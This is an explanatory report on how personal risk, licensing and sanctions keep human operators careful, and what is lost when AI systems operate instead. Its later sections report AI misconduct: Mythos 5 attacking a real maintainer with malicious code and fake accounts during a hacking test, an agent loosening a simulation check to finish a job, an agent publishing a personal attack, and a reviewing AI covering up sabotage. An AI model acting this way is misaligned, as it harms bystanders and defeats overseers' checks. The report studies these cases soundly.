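*Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling) reviewed 34 studies, with searches up to 2009. In the five studies that allowed the comparison, crashes among 16-year-olds fell by a median of 15.5% in the first year, and by between 8% and 27% in individual programmes. These rates count crashes per person of that age, including those who don't drive, so part of the drop comes from teenagers driving less. Rates per licensed driver generally fell too. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes* notes that none of the evidence came from randomised trials,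 because governments change licensing laws for everyone at once.

The restrictions might also delay crashes instead of preventing them, if young drivers miss practice they need later. *Stronger teen graduated driver licensing program show mixed results* (2011) describes research linking stronger programmes to more fatal crashes among 18-year-olds. Weast judges that the most recent studies do not support this worry.

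During the period studied, Ohio's full licensing requirements applied only to applicants under 18, which makes the state a useful comparison. These applicants had to take 24 hours of classes and 8 hours of professional lessons, practise for 50 hours and hold a learner's permit for six months. Those aged 18 or over could take the road test without meeting these requirements. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, followed people who applied for a first licence in 2018.

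| Age when licensed | Full requirements | Crashes per 1,000 drivers in first year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Yes | 130 |
| 17 | Yes | 158 |
| 18 | No | 180 |
| 19–20 | No | 156 |
| 21–24 | No | 131 |

Drivers licensed at 18 crashed the most, although age alone should have made them safer than those licensed at 16. People who wait until 18 may differ from those who start early, for example because their families have less money. After the researchers adjusted for test results and for neighbourhood income and education, drivers licensed at 16 still had 19% fewer crashes than those licensed at 18. The researchers did not know how many miles anyone drove, and differences in mileage could explain some of the remaining gap.

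The Ohio figures also show that each failed attempt before passing the licensing test was associated with 8% more crashes in the first year. The test therefore detects a real but small difference in risk, and many people who pass it will later crash.

It is less clear whether training itself helps. In *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training*, Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2025) count only one earlier randomised trial of on-road lessons, a 1983 study in DeKalb County, Georgia. A 2011 re-analysis of its data found 13.1% fewer crashes in the first six months, but the benefit did not last. Their own trial assigns about 1,000 learners in Pennsylvania to professional lessons, online training in spotting hazards, or a course that teaches no driving skills, and should finish collecting its main data in December 2027. Weast reports that skid-control courses even seem to increase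 crashes, particularly among young men, perhaps because they become overconfident.

### Ability and motive

A licensing test shows what an operator can do while an examiner watches. Regulators can also use repeated tests to remove a poor operator before she hurts anyone. On flights that nobody observes, personal danger can still give a pilot a reason to turn back, even when no inspector would know she had continued.

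There is little evidence for the second half of this division, that personal danger is enough to keep unobserved operators careful. In one randomised trial that Weast describes, a device that warned teenagers about risky driving had no effect until their parents received the information too. In another study, speeding fell consistently only when the device warned the driver, reported her to her parents if she carried on, and did not report her if she slowed down. These teenagers already risked dying in a crash, yet reports to their parents still changed how they drove. Experienced pilots may respond differently, but nobody has run the same experiment on them.

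The threat of losing a licence has had even less testing. BasicMed changed who examines a pilot's health, and graduated licensing changed training, age limits and restrictions together, so neither isolates the effect of revocation. The threat can give a pilot a reason to refuse an aircraft she doubts is safe, and a justification to give an employer who wants her to fly it. But it can also lead a pilot to hide an illness, as the Germanwings investigators suspected.

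Airlines already measure skill in simulators, where a captain who mishandles an engine failure may lose her job but not her life. The test shows whether she can fly the aircraft on one engine. It is much weaker evidence of whether she would delay a fully booked flight over a doubtful warning light, because she knows the examiner is watching.

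## How are human operators kept careful when they are not in danger?

Air traffic controllers can cause a collision and surgeons can kill a patient without being in physical danger themselves. They do risk their careers, and they work under rules meant to catch errors early. Remote pilots, remote drivers and ship masters who work ashore are now in a similar position, and regulators disagree about how many of the same safeguards they need.

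### The rules for controllers and surgeons

The table compares the main safeguards in the United States.

| | Air traffic controller | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | FAA credential, plus a rating for the facility | State medical licence, plus permission from each hospital |
| Supervision | An instructor who can take over during training, then usually a supervisor in the room | Years of supervised residency, then mostly independent work |
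| Recording | Radio, telephone and radar | Written notes, and video only occasionally |
| Incident reporting | Confidential reports, plus software that detects aircraft flying too close together | Hospital reporting systems and internal case reviews |
| Discipline | Retraining, suspension or dismissal | Loss of hospital permission or licence |
| Lawsuits | Against the federal government | Against the surgeon, whose insurer usually pays |
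| Criminal charges | Rare | Rare |

Surgeons face more legal risk than air traffic controllers, but controllers' work is much easier to check. A controller must keep aircraft a set distance apart, usually three nautical miles near an airport and five elsewhere, or 1,000 feet vertically. If two aircraft come closer than that, something has gone wrong, and radar records it even if nobody aboard noticed. Surgery has no equivalent measure, because a patient may die after a perfect operation or recover after a careless one. Surgeons also write much of the record of their own operations.

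This difference affects how quickly anyone can remove a bad operator. Collisions are too rare to reveal which air traffic controllers are careless, but managers can also learn from near misses. Hospitals rely more on colleagues willing to speak up and managers willing to act. Christopher Duntsch, a neurosurgeon in the Dallas area, injured more than 30 patients, two of whom died, before the Texas Medical Board suspended his licence in 2013. One hospital had let him resign without reporting him to the national database that hospitals check before hiring. He was convicted in 2017 and sentenced to life in prison.

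Punishment can also discourage people from reporting mistakes. In 2008 the FAA introduced a confidential scheme that usually spares air traffic controllers from discipline if they report their own errors, unless their conduct was deliberate, criminal, or involved drugs or alcohol. The agency gives up some of its power to punish in exchange for information. The Germanwings investigators wanted a similar arrangement to encourage pilots to report illness.

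Some countries have been harsher. After 176 people died in a collision over Zagreb in 1976, a Yugoslav court sentenced one of the controllers to seven years in prison. Fellow controllers campaigned for him, and he served a little over two.

### The record of air traffic control

Air traffic control shows that operators can keep others safe without sharing the danger. Controllers would not be hurt in a crash, yet for almost 34 years, between a runway collision at Los Angeles in February 1991 and the collision near Washington in January 2025, no collision between aircraft under the control of an American tower killed anyone aboard an airliner. The FAA handled several hundred million flights in that time. In the six days around Thanksgiving 2026 alone, it managed 264,511, according to RTTNews' *Busiest Thanksgiving Air Travel Week In 16 Years* (2026).

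Much of this record comes from safeguards designed with the expectation that controllers will make mistakes. The required distances between aircraft leave room to correct an error. Pilots repeat important instructions so the controller can catch misunderstandings. Software warns the controller if two aircraft are converging, and large airliners carry a separate system that warns their crews.

In the Los Angeles collision, a controller told a commuter aircraft to wait on the runway, lost track of it, and cleared a Boeing 737 to land on the same runway. More than 30 people died. The NTSB found that the probable cause was mainly the tower managers' failure to provide the required backup for controllers, and the FAA's poor oversight of those managers.

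The same approach works for attention. In March 2011 two airliners landed at Washington's Reagan National Airport without help from the tower because the only controller on duty had fallen asleep. The FAA responded by adding a second overnight controller there and at more than two dozen other towers. Physical danger might not have kept the controller awake, since in 2008 both pilots of a small airliner in Hawaii fell asleep and flew past their destination with passengers aboard.

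But controllers give their instructions to pilots, who are usually aboard the aircraft and can question or refuse any instruction that looks dangerous. Air traffic control therefore shows that operators who are not in physical danger can work very safely as part of a system in which other operators are. It doesn't show that the same methods would be enough if none of the operators were in danger.

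Pilots have their own lives at stake, but this does not always save them from a controller's error. On 1 July 2002, a controller in Zurich was working alone at two stations while his colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the main telephone lines and part of the control centre's collision warning system. He noticed late that an airliner and a cargo jet were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany, and told the airliner's crew to descend. The airliner's own warning system told them to climb, but they obeyed the controller. The cargo crew followed their own system and also descended. The aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board the two planes died. A Swiss court later convicted four managers at the company that ran the control centre.

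Near misses also help only if somebody acts on them. After the 2025 collision near Washington, the NTSB found 15,214 cases between October 2021 and December 2024 in which an airliner and a helicopter near Reagan National were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA already had the data behind these figures, but the helicopter route stayed open until the collision.

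### What changes when patients cannot sue

Of the consequences surgeons can face for mistakes, researchers have been best able to study lawsuits, because of an unusual rule in US military medicine. Under the Feres doctrine, established by the Supreme Court in 1950, members of the armed forces generally cannot sue the government for injuries connected with their service. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Medical Malpractice and the Feres Doctrine* (2021) explains that most lower courts apply this to malpractice by military doctors. Soldiers' families and military retirees, however, can sue.

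The economists Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used the rule to estimate how the threat of a lawsuit changes care. The right to sue depends on who the patient is and where the treatment takes place:

| Patient | Military hospital on base | Civilian hospital off base |
|---|---|---|
| On active duty | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| Family member or retiree | Can sue | Can sue |

Frakes and Gruber compared active-duty patients treated on base, who could not sue, with those treated off base, who could. They then subtracted the on-base/off-base difference for patients who could sue in both places, because the two kinds of hospital may treat everyone differently. The remaining difference should reflect the right to sue. As a second test, they used the closure of several base hospitals, which sent many active-duty patients to civilian doctors they could sue.

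Frakes and Gruber's data covered nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013, according to *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary by NBER, the US research organisation that first circulated the study. Using both methods, they found that patients who could not sue received about 5% less hospital care. The difference was largest in diagnosis, where these patients had 22% less testing. They found no sign that these patients were more likely to die or return to hospital.

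The extra tests fit Shavell's example of the unnecessary electrocardiogram. *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine*, a survey of US neurosurgeons, found that 72% said they had ordered scans solely to protect themselves, and 66% said they had consulted other doctors for that reason. The survey shows that the practice is common, but it doesn't measure how many of each surgeon's scans were unnecessary, so the military study is better evidence of the size of the effect.

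The doctors in the military hospitals had little of their own money at stake. If a soldier's wife sues over treatment on a base, the defendant is the United States, and federal law protects the doctor from having to pay. The comparison with family members therefore suggests that doctors order more tests for patients who can sue, even when the government would pay if it lost. They may be protecting their professional records or trying to avoid the trouble of a claim.

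The study cannot rule out that lawsuits improve safety. Active-duty patients tend to be young and healthy, so few die in hospital, and a modest decline in the quality of care would be hard to detect. Frakes and Gruber call their evidence on spending "suggestive", and the NBER summary describes the results on outcomes as inconclusive. Military doctors are also more likely to be on a salary, so they may gain less from ordering tests than doctors who charge for each one.

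The doctors could also still lose their licences and positions, so the study is weak evidence about what happens when every kind of exposure is removed at once. Incident reporting is a less likely explanation for the steady outcomes. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2018 government audit found that the military's fragmented process for tracking serious medical incidents had led to missing and incomplete reports.

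The rule has since changed under a law passed for the 2020 fiscal year, which lets injured service members ask the Defense Department for compensation, though they still cannot sue. Researchers could now study whether doctors ordered more tests for service members once claims became possible.

### Drone pilots and the proposed Part 108

The FAA currently regulates most commercial drone flights in the US through the individual pilot. Under Part 107, a remote pilot must be at least 16, pass a written test on subjects such as weather and airspace, and complete free online training every two years. There is no flying test or medical examination. If the pilot breaks the rules, the FAA can fine her or take away her certificate. She must normally keep the drone in sight, and companies that want to fly farther need a waiver.

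For those longer flights, the proposed Part 108 would move the approval from the person to the company.

| | Part 107 | Proposed Part 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs FAA approval | The remote pilot | The company |
| Who is responsible for safety | The remote pilot | The company, through an operations supervisor |
| Individual test | Written FAA test | No FAA test for supervisors or flight coordinators |
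| Largest drone | Under 55 pounds | 1,320 pounds |
| What the FAA can withdraw | The pilot's certificate | The company's permit or certificate |

The law firm Perkins Coie explains that a company would need a permit for lower-risk flights over less populated areas, and a certificate for larger drones or bigger operations. Another firm, Knobbe Martens, notes that certificate holders would have to set up their own training programmes. Flights would generally stay below 400 feet and 87 knots, according to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*, from the trade site Autonomy Global, reports that one supervisor could oversee a whole fleet of highly automated drones in some operations.

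One alternative to dropping the individual certificate was to extend the Part 107 certificate to flights beyond visual line of sight, with added qualifications for particular aircraft and uses, as an FAA advisory committee had recommended. ATARC's *Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2023), a white paper from a US technology non-profit, lists this among the committee's main recommendations.

Pilot Institute, a company that trains drone pilots, wants the FAA to return to something similar by requiring flight coordinators to hold a Part 107 certificate with an extra rating for autonomous flights. It compares coordinators with airline dispatchers, who need an FAA certificate and 200 hours of training (DroneXL, 2025). Coordinators would need neither, and Pilot Institute fears that companies would create minimal training programmes. As a training company, it would profit from the requirement it proposes,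 but that does not make the comparison wrong.

The unions also object to the standards for companies and aircraft. TTD, the AFL-CIO's federation of transport unions, complains in its comment on the proposal that standards for managers, aircraft and pilots would be lower than in traditional commercial aviation (TTD, 2025). It endorses the comments of the airline pilots' and air traffic controllers' unions, and supports the pilots' call for the FAA to vet each operation, including what its aircraft can do. Daleo reports in *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal* that pilots' groups also worry that drones would have right of way over some crewed aircraft and might fail to detect others.

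TTD points out that the proposal relies on automated services from outside companies, rather than air traffic controllers, to keep these drones apart. The FAA's preliminary view is that traditional traffic control would be out of proportion to the low risk. A drone flight could therefore lack both the pilot who shares the danger and the controller who watches from the ground, the two people who make airline flights safe.

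Drone companies reply that the flying is mostly automatic and that they already have safety records to judge. Their associations asked the FAA to let companies with good records under existing waivers move easily to the new rule, according to DLA Piper. The proposal has no clear way to do this and would end new Part 107 waivers for flights beyond visual line of sight. The companies also want clear rules soon. Keller Cliffton, head of the delivery company Zipline, told an industry event that regulatory uncertainty was the fastest way to freeze private investment, FedScoop reports. His argument supports finishing the rule but doesn't justify leaving out a certificate.

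The companies have a good point about skill. A coordinator who selects a route on a screen does not need to know how to land in a crosswind, and an empty drone below 400 feet usually threatens fewer people than an airliner. But a certificate does more than prove skill, because the FAA can revoke it, and the revocation still applies when the holder changes employers. Without certificates, a company can dismiss a careless coordinator and a competitor can hire her without knowing why she left, much as Duntsch moved on from the hospital that let him resign. The threat of losing a certificate can also help a coordinator refuse a dangerous flight, as it can help a pilot.

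The final rule was still under White House review in early December 2026, AVweb reports, so it could still add requirements for individuals.

### Remote drivers in Germany

In Germany, an ordinance that took effect on 1 December 2025 as a five-year trial allows remote driving on public roads in approved areas. The person at the control station is legally the driver. She needs an ordinary driving licence for that type of vehicle and training in remote driving, and she faces the usual penalties for bad driving.

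This arrangement suits remote drivers, who steer and brake themselves. They therefore face much the same consequences as any other motorist, except that a crash will not hurt them. The experiments with remote driving suggest that their extra training should concentrate on judging distance and speed from a screen. The arrangement would be harder to apply to someone who only approves manoeuvres proposed by software. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous vehicles treats that job separately. It requires a "technical supervisor" to be able to switch the vehicle off and authorise manoeuvres remotely, but not to watch the road continuously.

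### Ship masters ashore

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous and remotely controlled cargo ships in May 2026. It took effect on 1 July as a voluntary standard. IMO expects a binding version to enter into force on 1 January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026).

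The code keeps one named person responsible for each ship. Its text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), calls for a human master who has the means to intervene when necessary, at all times, even when software is steering. Masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one can be in charge at a time. A master who takes over must first have enough time to understand the situation.

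IMO expects people who control the ship from shore to be at least as qualified as the international convention on seafarers' training requires, and to have further training in remote operation. The FAA proposed almost the opposite for drones, removing the individual certificate because automation would do most of the flying. Some of the difference is reasonable, because cargo ships are much larger than drones and a collision could kill another ship's crew or cause a major oil spill.

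Under the code, each shore centre also needs a separate certificate for every ship it controls, with regular inspections. The authorities may have to review a centre's approval to control one ship before it takes on a second. Staffing plans should allow for fatigue and rest, and watch duties should be designed to keep people attentive. The ship's systems must record enough data to reconstruct its operation, including decisions made by software, and keep it for at least 30 days. Investigators can ask for these records. These measures resemble the ones that make controllers' mistakes visible.

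Naming a responsible master leaves open what she would be liable for. The trade site gCaptain reports that an earlier IMO review identified unresolved problems with the master's legal role, the duties of remote operators and liability for automated decisions. A court might be reluctant to punish a master for a decision that software made in seconds, particularly if the shipping company had given her too little time or information to stop it.

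The master may work from shore only if nobody is aboard the ship. Otherwise, she should be physically present "to ensure the safety of personnel and operations". She therefore shares the danger with the people in her care, though IMO does not describe this as the rule's purpose, and a master aboard can also lead an evacuation or fight a fire. People on a fishing boat in the ship's path do not have the same protection, because their presence does not require the master to be aboard the ship.

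## What is lost when the operator is an AI system?

A ship master who works ashore can still lose her career and her liberty, while software that steers the same ship has nothing to lose. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US, argues that training software to behave better does not make up for this difference, because institutions rely on people's concern for their own future as well as on their good character.

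### How a sanction works before anything goes wrong

A laboratory that gives a scientist access to its supercomputer cannot be sure that she is honest, so it relies partly on its power to investigate her and restrict what she may do later. She knows about that power, so it affects her choices. DeBardeleben admits that this pressure is often weak and not always fair, but it is present whenever the scientist uses her access.

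An AI agent in a human operator's place does not face the same pressure, because it has no job or professional standing to lose. Engineers can correct it after a failure, but the prospect of correction gives it no personal loss to consider when it acts.

DeBardeleben therefore separates accountability from alignment, the training of a model to behave as people intend. He compares alignment to a moral upbringing. Societies value a good upbringing, but they also have courts, employers and professional bodies for when it fails.

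His main example is an agent assigned to rescue a set of physics simulations that keep failing. The agent can read the error logs, change the settings and resubmit the job. One check fails if a quantity that physics requires to stay constant, such as total energy, starts to drift. The agent could look for the cause, or it could loosen the check, accept less accurate answers or add artificial damping to mask the problem. Any of these shortcuts might let the job finish, but it would hide evidence that the scientists need.

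A scientist who deliberately loosened the check would know that doing so could later hurt her. The agent may predict equally well that a looser check will hide an error, but it may loosen the check anyway if its training or instructions reward finishing the job strongly enough. In the model of care, the operator learns the chance of an accident, p, and the harm, H, from prediction, but its share of the harm, s, stays at zero however good the predictions are. DeBardeleben adds that if the goal is wrong, better prediction can help an agent find shortcuts whose harm appears later.

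Training, like a threat, acts before the decision, so it could arguably serve the same purpose. If engineers penalise a model during training each time it loosens a check, it will probably loosen fewer checks afterwards. The two differ most in situations that nobody foresaw. A scientist who thinks of a new way to hide an error can work out that her employer would punish it, even if no rule mentions it. A model has only the tendencies that its training produced, and engineers cannot be sure which new situations those tendencies will cover.

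How much is lost depends on how well threats restrain people, which DeBardeleben does not measure. Seat belts barely changed how people drove, but New England bankers with less to lose made more fraudulent loans and took longer to admit losses. Loosening a check is more like the bankers' conduct than like driving, because it is deliberate, brings an immediate benefit and is hard for outsiders to see. DeBardeleben accepts that the missing threat may hardly matter for a program that only summarises logs.

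### What specialists say about punishing an AI system

*No One to Blame* draws on 15 earlier papers and interviews with 27 AI specialists (13 technical, seven legal and seven who study AI in its social setting). It sorts the reasons why accountability fails into nine categories. Two concern the nature of the system, namely that nobody can meaningfully sanction it and that it cannot understand or feel a sanction. The paper treats the system's inability to understand or feel sanctions as a logical reason why they cannot work, which better engineering or regulation would not remove.

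Interviewees often treated it as obvious that an AI system cannot be punished. "We cannot put an algorithm to jail," said an engineering manager. A computer science professor compared AI to a dog, whose owner you sue if it bites, which is close to Hammurabi's rule for an ox known to gore. These remarks show how specialists think about the problem, but they are not evidence of how much punishment would have achieved. The interviews also came from a broader project on AI accountability, and one researcher coded all the transcripts.

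The owner of an AI agent can be hard to find. In one incident, an agent run with OpenClaw, an open-source program for AI agents, offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. After a maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. He estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. The agent had a website and accounts under an invented human identity, and for over a week nobody could identify the person who had set it running. That person's reputation was at risk only if someone found out who they were.

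### What software has in its favour

DeBardeleben concedes that people fail constantly and that many AI systems will outperform many people. Software does not tire, drink or show off, so it would not have fallen asleep as a controller did in the tower at Reagan National Airport. It also lacks some harmful incentives that come with a career. It has no reason to hide an illness to keep a licence, as the Germanwings co-pilot probably did, or to order unnecessary scans for fear of lawsuits.

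*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists other weaknesses that affect AI agents built on language models. These agents make up answers, lose track of long tasks, react to small changes in wording and often misstate how confident they are. Losing track of a long task has much the same effect as fatigue, but rest does not fix it.

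Engineers can also train software to give weight to harm suffered by other people. In the model of care, a trained weight w could take the place of the operator's own share of the harm:

x + w·p(x)·H

With the weight w set to 1, the software in the worked example would spend the full $30 on care even though it bore no personal risk. Unlike a pilot's fear for her own life, this weight would have no upper limit, so the software could take every passenger into account. If engineers could set the weight reliably, software might be more careful than a person who shares the danger.

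Developers cannot yet make an AI system give danger the weight that an operator at personal risk would, and it is hard even to tell how much weight a system gives it. A model may describe a danger correctly when asked and still act as if the danger did not exist.

### The replay of a hacking test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately left the real internet connected and turned off the safeguards that normally limit hacking by Anthropic's general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations.

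In the most serious run of a UK cyber test, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused (iTnews, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*).

During that run, Mythos 5's reasoning described the people it was attacking as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether correcting this mistake would stop the attack. In long tasks, software condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the internet was real and that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, with a simulator providing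 the outside world's responses so that nobody could be harmed.

The corrections did not lower the rate of attack. Even with all 16 in place, Mythos 5 went on to attack the maintainer, attempt an attack or prepare one in all 25 runs. The researchers also stopped at the same point and asked it directly about the attack. With about four corrections, most of its answers already stated that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person.

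An explicit instruction worked much better. The model continued in only 3 of 25 runs (12%) when the summary included an added section telling it not to attack. The instruction carried no penalty, so such a system can be restrained without a threat. But an operator that ignores a direct prohibition that often is still dangerous.

Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where their answers indicated that a real person would suffer. For three of them, this mismatch between answers and actions shrank or disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the original record, and that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

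Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, repeating each two to five times. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it stopped before trying, the main reason found in its recorded reasoning.

| Model | Company | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
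| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

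GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked too difficult, so it might attack if the task were easier. The low rates for Anthropic's newer models are also hard to interpret. The possibility that the exercise was a test of their behaviour appeared much more often in their reasoning than in Mythos 5's, where it came up in only 2% of runs. The newer models may have improved, or they may behave well mainly when they detect a test. GPT-6 Astra's result has a different problem, because in 89% of runs its reasoning correctly stated that the responses it received were fabricated.

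### Concern for others and fear of consequences

The replay shows that a model's answers about harm poorly predict what it will do in the middle of a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training to recognise harm when asked about it may not have fully carried over to its actions. They did not have access to the details of that training, so this remains a hypothesis.

The model's reasoning may also have led it to dismiss the danger. The researchers found 15 kinds of bad argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of Mythos 5's answers, the argument relied on a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, although many human programmers keep such files. Some answers treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, when it was in fact 2026. Every bad argument favoured the conclusion that would let the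 model continue its task. When the researchers asked again after each turn, Mythos 5's answers shifted towards calling the maintainer simulated as the work went on.

If an operator concludes that the victim does not exist, H is zero, and the trained weight w on harm to others has no effect, even if it is very high. Engineers would have to give the operator honest reasoning as well as good values.

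The maintainer in the replay really was simulated, so a model that treated the corrections as part of a test had some justification. Järviniemi and colleagues still think their main findings about Mythos 5 hold, partly because it mistook a real person for a simulated one in the original incident.

The replay cannot show whether a threat would have stopped the attack, because no version of it gave the model anything to lose. A human tester who attacked a stranger's project would risk dismissal and prosecution, which might make her check more carefully whether the stranger was real. The risk might also make no difference if she had already convinced herself that he wasn't, because she would not expect to be punished. Researchers would need to run people through the same exercise with different penalties to find out which is true. That experiment would not show whether anyone could give an AI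 system a comparable stake.

### The five functions without a person at risk

Self-interest no longer gives an AI operator a reason to be careful, and training can only partly replace that motive. Training is least adequate where nobody can check the work, as with the foundations in Taleb and Sandis's example of a builder. Engineers can reward a model only for what they can observe or measure, so they may reward an agent for getting a simulation to finish without noticing that it loosened a check to do so.

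Software does not need fear to stay attentive. A bored driver may stop checking her mirrors, but a program can check a rear camera many times a second for as long as it runs. Its lapses come from faulty sensors, limited memory or poor design, and engineers have to prevent those whether or not anyone is in danger.

Fatal crashes remove some careless pilots automatically. This automatic removal is lost when software flies the aircraft, because a crash that destroys one drone leaves the software running in every other drone that uses it. Deliberate removal still works, because it never depended on the operator having something to lose. A company can withdraw a faulty version without waiting for a disciplinary hearing, provided that someone has noticed the fault and the company is willing to act.

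**Willingness to refuse.** Training can imitate this quite well in some cases. At one point in the simulated exercises, Opus 5's reasoning included the statement that a plan to attack a third party was "categorically out of scope and not something I will do." But the responsible company controls how readily the model refuses, whereas an employer can pressure a pilot to fly an aircraft she thinks is unsafe but can't change how much she wants to survive. OpenAI, for example, had reduced its model's refusals of hacking work before the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

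Software that controls a helicopter would lose nothing in a crash, so its presence on board, unlike a mechanic's, is not a credible signal to passengers that the machine is safe. The software's statements can't replace that signal, as Mythos 5's answers about harm illustrate. Passengers need evidence from tests and accident records, or from people who have something to lose.

### When every operator has the same flaw

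A company can run thousands of copies of one model, and any flaw in the model is present in every copy. Suppose a service employs 10,000 human drivers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of having some dangerous habit. If the habits are independent, about ten drivers will have one, and there will almost never be more than 25. If one program with the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous flaw drives all 10,000 cars instead, the average number of cars driven dangerously is still ten, but the actual number will be either zero or 10,000.

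Machines of the same type can share a design fault. Regulators grounded the whole Boeing 737 MAX fleet after two crashes because every aircraft of that type had the same suspect design. Pilots trained at the same school may also share a bad habit, but they differ in experience and temperament. Replacing them with copies of one AI system extends the risk of a common design fault from the machine to the operator.

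This matters even if copies do not behave identically. Mythos 5, for example, took unauthorised actions in only nine of AISI's 43 runs. A flaw that appears even less often is easy to miss in testing. If it causes harm once in 10,000 runs, a trial of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of finding nothing, but a million runs in service will produce about 100 harmful ones, and many could occur before anyone realises they are connected.

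Copying also weakens the practice of having one operator check another. If two people each miss a particular kind of error 1% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only once in 10,000 cases. Two copies of an AI system with the same blind spot could both miss it once in 100, because their mistakes are not independent. Two hydraulic lines next to the same tyre have the same problem, since one burst can damage both.

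DeBardeleben describes a simulated experiment at Anthropic in which an AI research agent sabotaged a training run it objected to. A second AI system was supposed to review the agent's work, but it did not report the sabotage because it shared the objection. Using models from different companies can help, but DeBardeleben warns that models with similar training data and methods will share many weaknesses. In AISI's study, every model tested gave some bad arguments when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, all from Anthropic, often favoured the same bad arguments, though Mythos 5 used them more frequently.

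Shared software makes repairs easier. When a human driver learns from a near miss, other drivers may never hear about it, but a software update can reach every vehicle in a fleet overnight, along with any mistake it contains.

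## Could an AI system be given something to lose?

Software has nothing to lose partly because it cannot legally own anything. Several lawyers, economists and computer scientists propose letting AI agents hold money, contracts or a registration that a court could take away. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law should be able to sanction an AI agent as well as the people behind it, because a competent agent will avoid actions that set back its own goals.

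### Why sanction the software as well as its owner?

If a shop worker goes on a killing spree, a court may hold his employer liable for encouraging the crime or failing to take easy steps to prevent it. But it would be strange if the law could punish only the employer, since the worker knew his own plans and could easily have stopped himself. Arbel and colleagues think that people who deploy AI agents are often in the employer's position. They delegate work so that they don't have to make every decision, and watching every step would take most of the effort that delegating saves.

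The argument requires an AI system to have goals, but not to feel fear or pain. Arbel and colleagues say a system has a goal if it behaves in ways that tend to bring about some result and changes course when one route becomes blocked or expensive. An agent that runs a warehouse needs money for stock, and it needs computing power to run at all. If a court would take that money after a fraud, committing fraud would make the warehouse harder to run. An agent that could foresee this would have a reason to deal honestly, even if nobody had trained it to care about its suppliers.

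There is little evidence that AI agents respond to legal penalties this way. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which readers can change the penalties and see how language models adjust. The simulation can show that a model responds to a penalty described to it, but not that the model would do so in the middle of a long task. In the UK AI Security Institute's replays, Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even when directly instructed not to.

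### Which AI did it?

Arbel and colleagues imagine someone in 2030 asking an AI assistant to speed up their home internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends small open-source agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because one of these programs used a defence contractor's network without permission. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the program that approved the connection.

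Someone first has to connect the AI system's action to a person who can be held responsible for it, much as banks must know who their customers are. Arbel and colleagues call this "thin" identity. To sanction the AI itself, a court also needs "thick" identity, which means knowing which programs share a goal, so that a penalty will set that goal back.

They use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain the difficulty. If Anna always gets the blame and Betty does not care about her, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. But if each twin is content as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her savings, so a court has to punish both to deter them. Copies of an AI system could resemble either pair. They are rivals if each copy's goal is to be the one that helps the user, but if each copy's goal is that the user gets help from someone, the loss of one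 copy hardly matters to the rest.

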